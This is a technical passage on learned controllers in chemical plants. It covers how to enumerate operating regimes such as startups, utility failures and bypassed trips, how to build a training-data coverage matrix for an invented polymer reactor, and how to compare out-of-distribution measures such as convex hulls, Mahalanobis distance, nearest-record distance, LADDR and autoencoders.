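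It is unclear how often plants bypass safety devices during startup. Safety devices that were missing or failed when needed contributed to 19 of the 100 losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied. In 13 cases the cause was poor testing or maintenance, and in six somebody had deliberately defeated the device. In two losses, a local bypass had become a routine part of the operating procedure. Jarvis and Goddard don't break these cases down by operating mode, so the claim that bypassing is more common in startups rests on plant reviewers' experience. There is good reason to believe it, since some trips would prevent a plant from starting at all.

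A list of regimes should record which trips the procedure bypasses in each one, and for how long. If the procedure bypasses the low-flow trip while the controller is operating outside its training data, the plant loses the protection of both the trip and the controller's training.

### Building the list of regimes

To find the regimes missing from a plant's data historian, analysts need a separate source that identifies the regimes the plant can enter. Software can label operating states by clustering similar rows in the historian, but every cluster consists of recorded rows. Even with more sensors and the best possible algorithm, clustering can find only regimes that the historian has recorded.

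A good starting point is the law. Paragraph (f) of the US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires written procedures for seven operating phases:

- initial startup
- normal operation
- temporary operations
- emergency shutdown
- emergency operations
- normal shutdown
- startup after a turnaround or an emergency shutdown

CCPS guidance divides startups and shutdowns more finely, into ten transient operating modes. Its chapters pair a shutdown with the startup that follows it in five situations: normal operation, a planned stop of one process, a planned stop of a whole facility, an unscheduled shutdown and an emergency shutdown. The pairing matters because a startup depends on the state in which the shutdown left the plant. The invented polymer reactor has been emptied, cleaned and filled with nitrogen after a planned shutdown, but it may contain half-reacted polymer and live catalyst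 after an emergency one.

The ten modes still leave out much of what a learned controller will encounter. CCPS excludes major grade changes in polymer reactors and the switch between summer and winter operation in refineries, reasoning that plants practise these routinely, have good procedures for them and usually don't shut down. It also excludes infrequent tasks, workarounds and situations with no procedure, giving the example of a batch reactor fed the wrong reactant, which leaves a viscous mass that normal cleaning cannot remove. These exclusions are reasonable for a book about startups and shutdowns, but anyone assessing training data has to include the excluded regimes.

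The Chemical Processing article lists many of these regimes as transient operations. They include running with a major pump or compressor out of service, with a boiler unavailable, or with unusually high or low inventories. The list also includes tests of critical safety devices, unusual feedstocks, grade changes, catalyst regeneration and the lighting of heaters. Most of these look like steady running on a trend chart.

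In a separate pass, the team goes through the utilities (electricity, steam, cooling water, instrument air and nitrogen) and adds a regime for the failure of each one. CCPS includes a checklist for this purpose. Among the losses that Jarvis and Goddard traced to unplanned events, four began with a power failure, two with an equipment trip, and one each with the loss of steam and of cooling water. A plant can easily run for five years without any of these.

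Incident files are more useful if they come from many plants. Jarvis and Goddard point out that an individual operating company may never have a major loss, while its insurers have seen dozens. The company's own near misses and incidents at sister plants that use the same process also belong on the list.

Analysts consult operators last because operators can correct everything collected so far. ExxonMobil's method involves two operators, preferably from different shifts. The team also gathers concerns from the wider workforce and asks about risky practices that aren't written down. If the night shift regularly runs the reactor with a recycle valve half open because a pump vibrates, that is an operating regime, even if it departs from the manual.

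Clustering becomes useful once analysts have this list of regimes. It can show how often each regime occurred, and it sometimes finds a group of rows that matches none of them. An engineer can then ask the operators what was happening on the dates those rows were recorded.

### Reviewing a procedure step by step

Listing "startup" as a regime is still too coarse, because most startup accidents involve a startup that went wrong in some particular way. Analysts find those ways with procedure-based HAZOP, which Bridges and Marshall call the oldest form of HAZOP, dating from the 1960s at the British company ICI. The fullest version applies seven or eight guide words, such as "skip", "part of", "out of sequence" and "other than", to each step of a procedure. Bridges and Marshall recommend it for the most hazardous procedures. For most others, it is enough to ask what happens if nobody performs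 the step and what happens if somebody performs it wrongly.

The review runs roughly as follows:

1. The team checks the written procedure against what operators actually do. If it is less than 90% accurate, the plant rewrites it before going further.
2. The team states the assumed condition of the plant before the first step.
3. It breaks each step into single actions.
4. It puts the two questions to every action that changes the state of the plant, and records causes, consequences and safeguards.
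5. It looks behind "operator error" for reasons such as a confusing display, a badly labelled valve or two jobs at the same time.

Bridges and Marshall work through one step of an emergency procedure, in which the operator stops the olefin feed to both reactors after a refinery unit loses its cooling water. If the operator stops only one feed, the other reactor keeps receiving olefin without cooling and may run away. The same can happen more slowly if a bypass around the feed valve, which was missing from the written procedure, is open. The team also found that the procedure required the operator to close the feed valves before stopping the pump that pushed against them, so it recommended stopping the pump first.

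Each of these answers describes a plant state that a controller might have to handle, such as "one reactor fed, no cooling". For a training-data review, the team needs to write down each state and have someone search the historian for it. If the plant has never lost its cooling water, the historian will have no examples of operation without cooling.

The safeguards in such worksheets should also be reviewed when a network takes over control. One safeguard listed for the olefin step is that the field operator may hear fluid flowing through the valve. This still helps if the operator can overrule the controller quickly. But the network receives only the measurements in its input, and according to the worksheet, the flow meter is probably too insensitive to detect a small leak.

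Even when operators make frequent mistakes, a plant's data contains few of the possible ones. Suppose the invented reactor's startup procedure has 40 steps that change the state of the plant, grouped into ten tasks. With two questions per step, the review covers 80 deviations. Bridges and Marshall put the chance of an error during non-routine work at up to one in ten per task. At that upper rate, operators would make about one error per startup, so the two startups in the historian would contain about two of the 80 deviations. The operators presumably noticed and corrected both, which makes them valuable examples, but the other 78 would appear only in the review.

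The work is practical. Phillips 66 had to review all operating modes when it rebuilt its polyethylene plants in Pasadena, Texas, after an explosion in 1989. For the first plant, the team covered about 700 procedure steps in two and a half 40-hour weeks, or less than nine minutes a step. Reviewing continuous operation of the same plant had taken three and a half weeks.

Some regimes have no procedure to review. *Using the STAMP Systems-Based Approach to Identify Hazards* (2022) recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for transient states. STPA doesn't need a procedure or a piping drawing. The team diagrams the control structure in the transient state, showing what controls what, and looks for control actions that are unsafe or missing. A learned controller would appear in the diagram beside the operators and the safety system, so the team could ask what happens if the controller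 acts during a startup when everyone assumes it is off.

### How much ordinary reviews miss

Bridges and Marshall argue against relying on the HAZOP that most plants already have for the list of regimes. They claim that the usual reviews of continuous operation find only 5–10% of the accident scenarios that can occur during startup, shutdown and online maintenance. They also write that perhaps more than 80% of plants and projects don't analyse these modes at all, and that reviews miss perhaps 70% of the scenarios. These figures are roughly consistent if the 70% is an average over all plants. If four-fifths of the reviews miss 90–95% of the scenarios and the rest miss almost none, the average is 72–76%.

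The paper gives no data for the 5–10%. Bridges works for Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads the kind of review the paper recommends, and so has an interest in a low figure. Marshall was at OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, but the paper states that it does not represent OSHA policy.

A review at BP's Texas City refinery, done before the 2005 explosion there, shows how analysts can miss hazards in a regime they don't consider. The team reviewed a distillation column as it behaved in continuous running. It decided that a switch for very high liquid level was not critical, because neighbouring units would reveal a level problem and an operator would see it in the sight glass. Those assumptions were reasonable for continuous running. During startups, however, operators routinely filled the column above the switch, and swings in the neighbouring units were normal, so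 nobody would have taken them as a warning.

Independent evidence supports the direction of the claim. Jarvis and Goddard found that inadequate hazard analysis contributed to 33 of the 57 losses that did not begin with a mechanical failure. They write that refining and petrochemical companies still rarely review procedures step by step, and that better attention to transient operations could have prevented several of the losses. Their loss data are independent of Bridges, although they cite one of his papers when they recommend the remedy. Clarke, also an insurance engineer, agrees that reviews concentrate on steady running, but relies largely on the same loss data and so does not provide a second confirmation. *Addressing Modes of Operation in Process Hazard Analysis (PHA)*, from Primatech, another consultancy, says only that "some companies" focus exclusively on normal operation.

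ExxonMobil's experience may be the best evidence, because the company was reviewing its own plants. It schedules a transient-operation HAZOP after a unit's second conventional HAZOP, when further conventional reviews usually yield little. According to the Chemical Processing article, 27 of these transient-operation studies produced about 1,200 findings, or about 44 per study. Many of the findings may have been minor, since making a sentence in a procedure clearer counts as one, and the article does not include a count of new accident scenarios.

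In Duguid's figures, the share of incidents with a missing or unsatisfactory HAZOP fell from 60% before 1970 to 27% in 2000–2005, but the share that occurred outside normal operation did not fall. This pattern is consistent with reviews having improved mainly for normal operation. It is weak evidence, however, because the share can stay constant while accidents become rarer both in normal operation and outside it.

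The 5–10% figure is an experienced reviewer's guess. Testing it would require a trial in which separate teams review the same units by both methods and someone counts the scenarios each team finds. Whatever the true figure, an existing HAZOP that never mentions startup is not evidence that startup has no hazards.

### The coverage matrix

A coverage matrix lists each regime alongside the independent events that represent it in the training data. To fill one in for the invented plant, suppose the reactor was running at both the start and the end of the five-year record. The planned shutdown came in year two and the emergency depressuring in year four, and a startup followed each. The plant changed its catalyst at the end of year three. Its temperature transmitters read no lower than 60 °C, and grade changes were evenly spread.

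In the verdicts below, a regime is covered if the data contain at least ten independent events on the present equipment, with working instruments and a record of the actions taken. It is absent if the data contain no events on the present equipment, and partly covered otherwise.

| Regime | Independent events | Who was in control | Instrument validity | Equipment changes since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
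| Steady running, each grade | About 30 runs | Loops and supervisory control | In range | 18 runs on old catalyst | Covered |
| Grade change, each direction | 30 | Operators and supervisory control | In range | 18 on old catalyst | Covered |
| Feed switch | 4 | Loops and supervisory control | In range, but no measurement of the catalyst poison | 2 on old catalyst | Partly covered |
| One of two cooling pumps out of service | 3 | Loops, with operators watching | In range, but no record of pump status | 1 on old catalyst | Partly covered |
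| Planned shutdown | 1 | Operators | Flows below range near the end | Old catalyst | Absent |
| Startup after planned shutdown | 1 | Operators | Temperatures off-scale below 60 °C | Old catalyst | Absent |
| Emergency depressuring | 1 | Operator's push-button, then safety system | 15 rows, with valve command but not position | None | Partly covered |
| Startup after emergency depressuring | 1 | Operators | Temperatures off-scale below 60 °C | None | Partly covered |
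| Loss of cooling water | 0 | – | – | – | Absent |
| Loss of power or instrument air | 0 | – | – | – | Absent |
| Startup with catalyst added before cooling water is running | 0 | – | – | – | Absent |

The analysts needed sources other than the process historian to compile this table. Operators supplied the pump entry, remembering three occasions that the engineers then dated from maintenance logs. The two utility failures came from a checklist, and the last row came from the procedure review.

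The two startups should be counted separately because one began with an empty, clean reactor and the other with whatever the emergency left behind. Each is then a sample of one, which raises the upper bound on the chance of an unseen upset from 78% to 95%. The startup after the planned shutdown also used the old catalyst, so the data give no bound for that regime on the present plant.

An engineer can recover some of this by splitting a startup into phases. Purging the reactor with nitrogen does not depend on the catalyst, so both startups still count as examples of purging. The old startup is no longer a useful example of adding the catalyst or bringing the reaction up to rate. The engineer needs a chemical reason for each phase, because otherwise splitting the startup only makes the record appear to cover more than it does.

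A regime that counts as covered can still be risky. Each direction of grade change has 12 events on the present catalyst, and even if none of them led to an upset, the chance of one per change could be as high as 22%, by the same 95% bound. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a few hours of off-specification polymer, but not if an upset could rupture the reactor, so the threshold of ten events should rise with the severity of the consequences. For the most dangerous regimes, no realistic number of recorded events will be enough, and the plant has to rely on something other than the data.

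The verdict also depends on the network's purpose, since manual startups are more useful for fitting a plant model than for training a policy that copies the supervisory controller. A team considering both uses should fill in the last column once for each.

The first two regimes in the matrix, steady running and grade changes, account for nearly all of the 2.6 million rows of data. A network could therefore score well on a random sample of the historian even if it handled the other nine regimes badly. Each regime that is absent or only partly covered needs its own entry in the hazard study, with a planned response.

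Analysts have to update the matrix when the plant changes. On the day the reactor received its new catalyst, every regime that depends on the catalyst, including steady running, dropped to "absent". Grade changes happen about six times a year in each direction, so it took about 20 months to reach ten events in each direction again. Startups happen twice every five years, so ten would take 25 years, even if they were all of the same kind.

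## How a training envelope is measured

People fill in a coverage matrix offline, one event at a time. A running controller needs a finer test that calculates how far the plant's current readings lie from the training data. Engineers can choose from at least seven such measures, which give conflicting results even in simple cases.

### Where a fitted function has no data

Training looks for the function $f$ with the smallest squared error over the records:

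$$\sum_i \left( f(x_i) - y_i \right)^2$$

If a function $g$ equals zero at every recorded $x_i$, then $f + g$ has exactly the same error on the recorded data as $f$, whatever values $g$ takes elsewhere. The data therefore provide no basis for choosing between $f$ and $f + g$. Which function training produces depends on the form of the model and the training algorithm, and different kinds of model give different outputs at the same unfamiliar point.

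Suppose the cooling valve of the invented reactor stayed between 40% and 60% open throughout the training data, and the controller needs a prediction for 90%. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into boxes and stores one number per box. The outermost boxes have no outer edge, so the prediction at 90% is the same as at 60%. A Gaussian process returns to its prior mean, the value it predicts before it has any data. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* sets the prior mean to the average of the training outputs. The model can then predict that opening the valve past 60% weakens the cooling.

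How a neural network behaves outside its training range depends on its activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training range, the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line in any direction from the origin. With the valve at 90%, the network would extend the slope it had near 60%, although a real valve's effect often flattens out. According to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), networks with tanh units, whose curve levels off at both ends, tend towards a constant instead.

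Other architectures are harder to predict. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, extrapolate reasonably well when the recent past is a good guide to the future, and fail when it isn't. During a startup, the hours of heating are a poor guide to how the plant will behave once the reaction takes hold.

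The network's output gives no warning of any of this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, a worked example from the software company MathWorks, trains a network to recognise normal running and 17 faults in simulated data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark plant. The network was 99.9% accurate on new runs of the same kinds, but it labelled every run "fault-free" if it had one of three faults missing from the training data.

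The network's confidence in its labels was slightly lower on the unknown faults, so a confidence limit can partly separate them from the known runs. One limit accepted 92.5% of the known runs and 0.07% of the unknown ones, while a looser limit accepted 94.6% and 30%. MathWorks set the first limit using examples of the three unknown faults, examples a plant would not have. The example also gives no separate acceptance rate for fault-free runs, which make up only 500 of the 9,000 known test runs. A limit could therefore reject all the fault-free runs and still accept 94% of the known runs. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) states that confidence-based methods often struggle when manufacturing data shift over time.

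### Ranges, hulls and ellipses

The simplest measure that does not rely on the model's own confidence checks each variable separately. A state $x$ passes if every variable $j$ lies within its recorded range:

$$\min_i x_{ij} \le x_j \le \max_i x_{ij}$$

A box bounded by the lowest and highest recorded value of each variable catches a pressure higher than any in the records. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) states that the vast majority of earlier publications used such a box to limit the inputs of fitted models. It suits simulated data laid out on a regular grid, but plant records rarely fill a box, because plant variables move together.

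Suppose feed rate and coolant flow have a correlation of 0.9, and both are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At the point (2, 2), both flows are high. At (2, −2), the feed is high and the coolant is low, which is dangerous and has never happened. A box from −3 to 3 on each variable contains both points.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. With $\mu$ as the mean of the records and $\Sigma$ as their covariance matrix, its square is

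$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

For two standardised variables with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The point (2, 2) scores $(4 - 7.2 + 4)/0.19 \approx 4.2$ and (2, −2) scores $(4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80$. If the data follow a normal distribution, 99% of rows score below 9.2, so the test accepts the first point and rejects the second. The accepted region is an ellipse that covers about 35% of the box. With ten such pairs, about 0.003% of the box would pass all ten tests.

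The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains every record, like a rubber band stretched around points on a board. A state lies inside it if some weighted average of the records equals that state:

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The hull also excludes (2, −2), and it works even if the data aren't normally distributed. But it has to contain every record, so a single bad reading can stretch it. With many dozens of variables, most new records from ordinary operation tend to fall just outside the hull, because being extreme in any one of many directions is enough to put a record there.

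### Two grades and the space between them

The hull and the ellipse both treat the data as one cluster without gaps, but the invented plant makes two grades, so its data form two clusters. The example assumes that each cluster is round, with grade A centred on (−5, −5) and grade B on (5, 5). The first coordinate is hydrogen concentration and the second is reactor temperature, both in units of the standard deviation within one grade. During a grade change, operators move the hydrogen first and the temperature afterwards, so the plant passes (5, −5) on the way from A to B and (−5, 5) on the way back. If each change takes six hours, the 60 changes make up 0.8% of the rows.

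To change grades faster, a learned controller may move both variables together, straight through the midpoint (0, 0). No records lie near the midpoint, but it is inside both the box and the hull, and a single ellipse fitted to all the rows gives it a squared distance of 0, the best possible score. The centre of grade A scores about 1. The corner (5, −5), which the plant has passed 30 times, scores about 44 and fails.

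An engineer who knows that there are two grades can fit one ellipse to each, and the midpoint then scores 50 against both. In a plant with unlabelled regimes, someone first has to find the clusters. Schweidtmann and colleagues do this with persistent homology, a method from topology:

1. Join every pair of records that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and fill in any group whose members are all joined.
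2. Increase $\varepsilon$ gradually, and note how many separate pieces and holes the joined records form.
3. Treat pieces and holes that last over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ as real, and short-lived ones as noise.

If they find a lasting gap or hole, they fit a one-class support vector machine. Otherwise, they use the convex hull. The one-class machine accepts a state when

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2} - \rho \ge 0$$

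Training selects some of the records $x_i$ near the boundary, gives them weights $\alpha_i$, and sets the threshold $\rho$ (here no longer a correlation). Each selected record contributes a bump, and a state is inside the envelope if the bumps there add up to at least $\rho$. The engineer chooses $\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrow, so the boundary closely surrounds individual records, and a small $\gamma$ makes them wide enough to cover a real gap in the data.

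Schweidtmann and colleagues compared the two boundaries on eight data sets they generated, each with two variables. They trained a neural network on each data set to approximate a known function, then searched inside each boundary for the input with the lowest predicted output. The errors below are the differences between the network's prediction and the true function's value at that input.

| Shape of the data | Lasting gap or hole found | Error with hull | Error with one-class machine |
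|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | No | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | Yes | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | No | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | Yes | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | Yes | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | Yes | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | No | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The largest improvement is for the banana, which has a dent but no hole. Persistent homology cannot detect a dent, as the paper acknowledges, so the paper's rule would have selected the hull, with its error of 8.52. The rule would also have selected the hull for the first box, where noisy outliers stretched it. In these tests the one-class machine was never noticeably worse than the hull, and the search took less than a second with either boundary. It would have been simpler to use the one-class machine every time and keep persistent homology for learning about the data.

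The one-class machine has another setting, $\nu$, which caps the share of training records that fall outside the boundary. Schweidtmann and colleagues set it to 3% because their data contained a few outliers. In the invented plant, startups and grade changes together make up just over 1% of the records, so a boundary could exclude all of them and still be well within the 3% limit.

### Distance to the nearest records

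A more direct approach is to measure how far the present state lies from the most similar records. If $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$ are the $k$ nearest records, the average distance is

$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(i)} \rVert$$

This method works for clusters, holes and dents. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* uses it with $k = 10$ on simulated startups, and counts a step as off-support if its distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances in held-out runs. Engineers should hold out whole runs. If they hold out random rows instead, nearly every row has a neighbour recorded a minute earlier, so the distances are tiny and the resulting limit flags ordinary operation.

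The ten nearest records may also be ten successive minutes of the same startup. A stricter version would take only the nearest record from each of several separate events. If it required three events, any state that occurs only in startups would fail in the invented plant, which has had only two startups.

Someone also has to decide how far is too far for each variable. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory and North Carolina State University, leave this choice to the engineer. Their measure, LADDR (Laplacian distributed decay for reliability), starts at 1 on a training record and decays exponentially with distance from the nearest one:

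$$L(x) = \exp\left( -2 \sqrt{(x - x_{(1)})^\top V^{-1} (x - x_{(1)})} \right)$$

The matrix $V$ holds a separate decay rate for each variable. Engineers set these rates by choosing an "extrapolation diameter", the width of the region around a single record where $L$ stays above 0.2. The study rejects a prediction when $L$ falls below 0.5, which happens 43% of the way from the record to the edge of that region.

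Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on simulated accidents in which one of the two coolant pumps slows down in the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a small sodium-cooled reactor. A neural network estimated the peak fuel temperature, which operators cannot measure directly, from the coolant temperature above the core and the total flow. They made the network inaccurate so that there would be errors for LADDR to detect, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10 °C. LADDR compared the two inputs and the estimated temperature with the training records. In the first set of accidents, the pump kept at least 51.6% of its speed, and a tenth of the data was used for training. In the second set, the speed fell to between 38.7% and zero, and none of the data was used for training.

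| | Pump keeps at least 51.6% of speed | Pump falls to 38.7% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Wrong estimates rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Wrong estimates accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Correct estimates rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Share of accepted estimates that were wrong | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Share of correct estimates rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |

Without the filter, about a quarter of the estimates in each set would have been wrong. LADDR caught 87% of the errors in the familiar accidents and 90% in the unfamiliar ones, but in the unfamiliar ones it also discarded more than a third of the correct estimates. Changing the diameters to reject more wrong estimates also rejects more correct ones. On the tuning data, the settings that accepted no wrong estimates rejected 10.5% of the correct ones. With the settings that rejected no correct estimates, 11.6% of the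 accepted estimates were wrong.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a problem with three variables, and the study limits LADDR to models without memory. LADDR's performance also depends partly on checking the temperature estimate, since a badly wrong estimate lies far from every record even when the inputs look normal.

### Reconstruction error and predictive uncertainty

Distances become less informative as the number of variables grows, so many engineers first compress the readings. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder $g$ that squeezes $n$ readings into a few numbers and a decoder $h$ that tries to restore them. Its reconstruction error is

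$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n} \lVert x - h(g(x)) \rVert^2$$

The method assumes that a network trained on normal data will reconstruct unfamiliar data poorly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that this assumption can fail completely. The proof begins with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A well-trained linear autoencoder does the same. Any point along the retained directions has a reconstruction error of exactly zero, however far it is from the training data.

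For the feed and coolant example, the main direction is the diagonal on which both flows rise together. A linear autoencoder that keeps only this direction gives (2, −2) an error of 4, correctly reflecting its distance from the diagonal. It gives (20, 20) an error of 0, even though both flows are twenty standard deviations above normal and the point's squared Mahalanobis distance is 421.

Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained small ones on a hundred points per cluster. Those with ReLU units almost perfectly reconstructed points well outside the data and points between two clusters, where the midpoint of the grade example lies. Those with sigmoid units, whose curve flattens at both ends, extrapolated less but still left a band of low error between the clusters. In a test on handwritten digits, Bouman and Heskes constructed an image unlike any training digit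 that had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on a real training image was 8.47. The failure did not appear in every trained network, and it sometimes vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next. None of these tests used plant data, but *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) also says that the conditions under which the method is reliable remain poorly understood.

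Plant engineers have had a partial answer since the early 1990s. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which calculates two numbers from the principal components. The squared prediction error measures how far a state lies from the retained directions, and a score statistic measures how far out it lies along them. The score statistic would catch (20, 20), but an autoencoder used by itself provides only the prediction error.

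A Gaussian process comes with its own measure. For records $x_1, \dots, x_N$, a kernel $k$ that describes how similar two inputs are, and measurement noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$, the variance of the prediction at $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top \left( K + \sigma_n^2 I \right)^{-1} k_x$$

Here $k_x$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the records, and $K$ holds those between the records. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is small near the data and rises to a fixed prior value far from them. A length scale $\ell$ for each variable determines how quickly it rises. With a common kernel and a single noiseless record, $\sigma$ reaches 10% of its prior value at a distance of $0.1\ell$, 80% at $\ell$ and 99% at $2\ell$.

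The length scales are fitted to the outputs, which is a weakness. A variable that barely affected the output during steady running will probably get a long length scale, and $\sigma$ will then stay low far outside the recorded range. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* warns that, away from the data, $\sigma$ depends on the kernel and its settings and does not directly measure data density. The paper reports two kernels that predicted held-out runs about equally well, and for both, error bars meant to contain 95% of the held-out values contained 94%. A check on recorded operation therefore cannot show which kernel gives the more trustworthy $\sigma$ elsewhere.

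The measures give these verdicts on the four test points:

| Measure | One grade: (2, −2) | One grade: (20, 20) | Two grades: midpoint | Two grades: corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are there records nearby?* | *No* | *No* | *No* | *Yes, from 30 grade changes* |
| Per-variable ranges | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Convex hull | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Mahalanobis distance, one ellipse | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
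| Nearest records | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| One-class machine, well tuned | Reject | Reject | Reject | Depends on $\nu$ |
| Linear autoencoder, one direction | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Gaussian-process $\sigma$ | Depends on $\ell$ | Depends on $\ell$ | Depends on $\ell$ | Depends on $\ell$ |

Only the nearest-record distance is correct for all four, so it is a sensible default when there are only a few variables. The Mahalanobis distance can serve as a check within each regime and takes little computation. Designers also build some of these measures into the controller as penalties. This use is more demanding because the controller then searches for actions that score well on them.

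### Actions, rates of change and recent history

A controller can go outside its training data by taking a new action in an ordinary plant state. In the simulated startups of *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, the controller could set the coolant anywhere from 280 to 400 K, but in all 100 recorded startups the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K. The records therefore contain no information on the effect of coolant at 360 K, even in a reactor state that occurs in every startup. An envelope that covered only states would accept a 360 K setting in that state.

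The direction and rate of change matter too. The invented reactor passes through 70 °C while warming up with fresh catalyst and again while cooling down during a shutdown, and the right action differs. The LADDR test is a clearer example. LADDR accepted half the estimates in the severe accidents, probably because a pump slowing to a standstill first passes through the speeds seen in the milder accidents. The ramp took equally long in both sets, so the pump slowed faster in every severe accident than in any mild one. In principle, the rate of change of pump speed would have distinguished the two sets from the start, but LADDR compared only levels.

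The envelope should therefore cover a longer list of quantities than the present readings, for example

$$z_t = \left( x_t,\; u_t,\; x_t - x_{t-1},\; x_{t-5},\; u_{t-5},\; \dots \right)$$

with $u_t$ as the action at time $t$. Schweidtmann and colleagues did something similar with about 10,000 records from a sulfur recovery unit at a plant in Priolo, Italy. Their networks used five gas and air flows, each at the present moment and five, seven and nine steps earlier, which makes 20 inputs. Persistent homology found several lasting holes and a separate cluster in these data, so they fitted a one-class machine. They then used the boundary to choose a single air-flow setting, but had no physical model of the plant with which to check how well it would have worked.

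Variables inside the controller also depend on past operation. Many controllers have an integrator, which keeps a running sum of past errors. In the recorded startups of *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, the old controllers' valves were at their limits and the integrators stayed frozen. Under the learned controller, the sums kept growing and early in a run reached values absent from the data, which temperature and concentration alone would not have shown.

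Each added variable spreads the data more thinly. If five flows can each be low, normal or high, adding three past values of each flow raises the number of combinations from 243 to about 3.5 billion, more than a thousand times the number of rows in the invented plant's historian. Most of these combinations are physically impossible, but the envelope will still flag more ordinary operation as its list of variables grows, so it is better to include only lags that match the real delays of the process.

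Including actions has improved detection only modestly in tests so far. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on six simulated control tasks. They rated each detector by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen abnormal moment higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. Adding the action to their own detector raised this probability from 0.949 to 0.958 and brought the alarm forward by about six time steps. But the same policy ran throughout these tests and nearly always took the same action in the same state, so the action added little information. A newly installed controller takes different actions in the same states, so the benefit in a plant is probably larger.

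Detector scores drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, which matters when judging a startup. When Mittag and colleagues pretended that a fault had begun partway through normal runs, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect it. They removed this effect by comparing each moment with the same moment of a normal run. An engineer can do the same by comparing hour ten of a startup with hour ten of earlier startups or, better, by comparing the same step of the procedure.

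### Changes that no reading shows

So far, every measure asks whether the readings and actions look familiar. But the plant's next state may also depend on something that no instrument measures:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t, h_t)$$

If the hidden quantity $h$ changes, the same readings $x$ and action $u$ lead to a different result, even though both can stay in the middle of the envelope.

Suppose the example plant receives a more active batch of catalyst. The temperature loop opens the cooling valve to 52% instead of 48%, and the reactor stays at its set-point. Both valve positions are common in the records, but the reactor is now closer to a runaway than at any time in the training data. A feed with less catalyst poison has the same effect. A hand valve left open on a bypass around the main feed valve is even harder to detect, because the control loop closes the main valve slightly to compensate.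 The bypass flow becomes apparent only when the controller shuts the main valve and feed continues to enter the reactor. The reactor's temperature transmitters can also fail to show a change whenever the vessel is below 60 °C.

A better test for such changes compares what happened with what a model of the plant predicted:

$$r_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{F}(x_t, u_t) \rVert$$

Mittag and colleagues compared this one-step prediction error, and a version that uses an ensemble of models, with measures that use only the current state. Their tasks include Acrobot (a two-link pendulum), LunarLander (a landing craft) and Breakout (a simple video game).

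| Hidden change | Mahalanobis distance | State autoencoder | One-step prediction error | Ensemble of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: all movements larger than before | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander: the same change | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LunarLander: the same change, arriving gradually | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| LunarLander: readings arrive late | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
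| Acrobot: weaker response to one particular action | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Breakout: all movements larger than before | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

For the two physical tasks, the state-only measures were close to guessing, and prediction error did better every time. Prediction error was still weak where the change was gradual, as with fouling and catalyst ageing, and weakest where only one action had a different effect, which is the case most like the open hand valve. Breakout was an exception because the change pushed the game into unfamiliar states, so the state-only measures were enough to detect it.

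Prediction error may be a less reliable test in a plant than in these simulations. Because feedback control keeps the recorded temperature nearly flat, a network can learn to predict "no change" for every valve position. That prediction stays accurate after the catalyst changes, as long as the old control loop keeps the temperature steady. The test also works only after the fact, because the error can't be measured until the plant responds.

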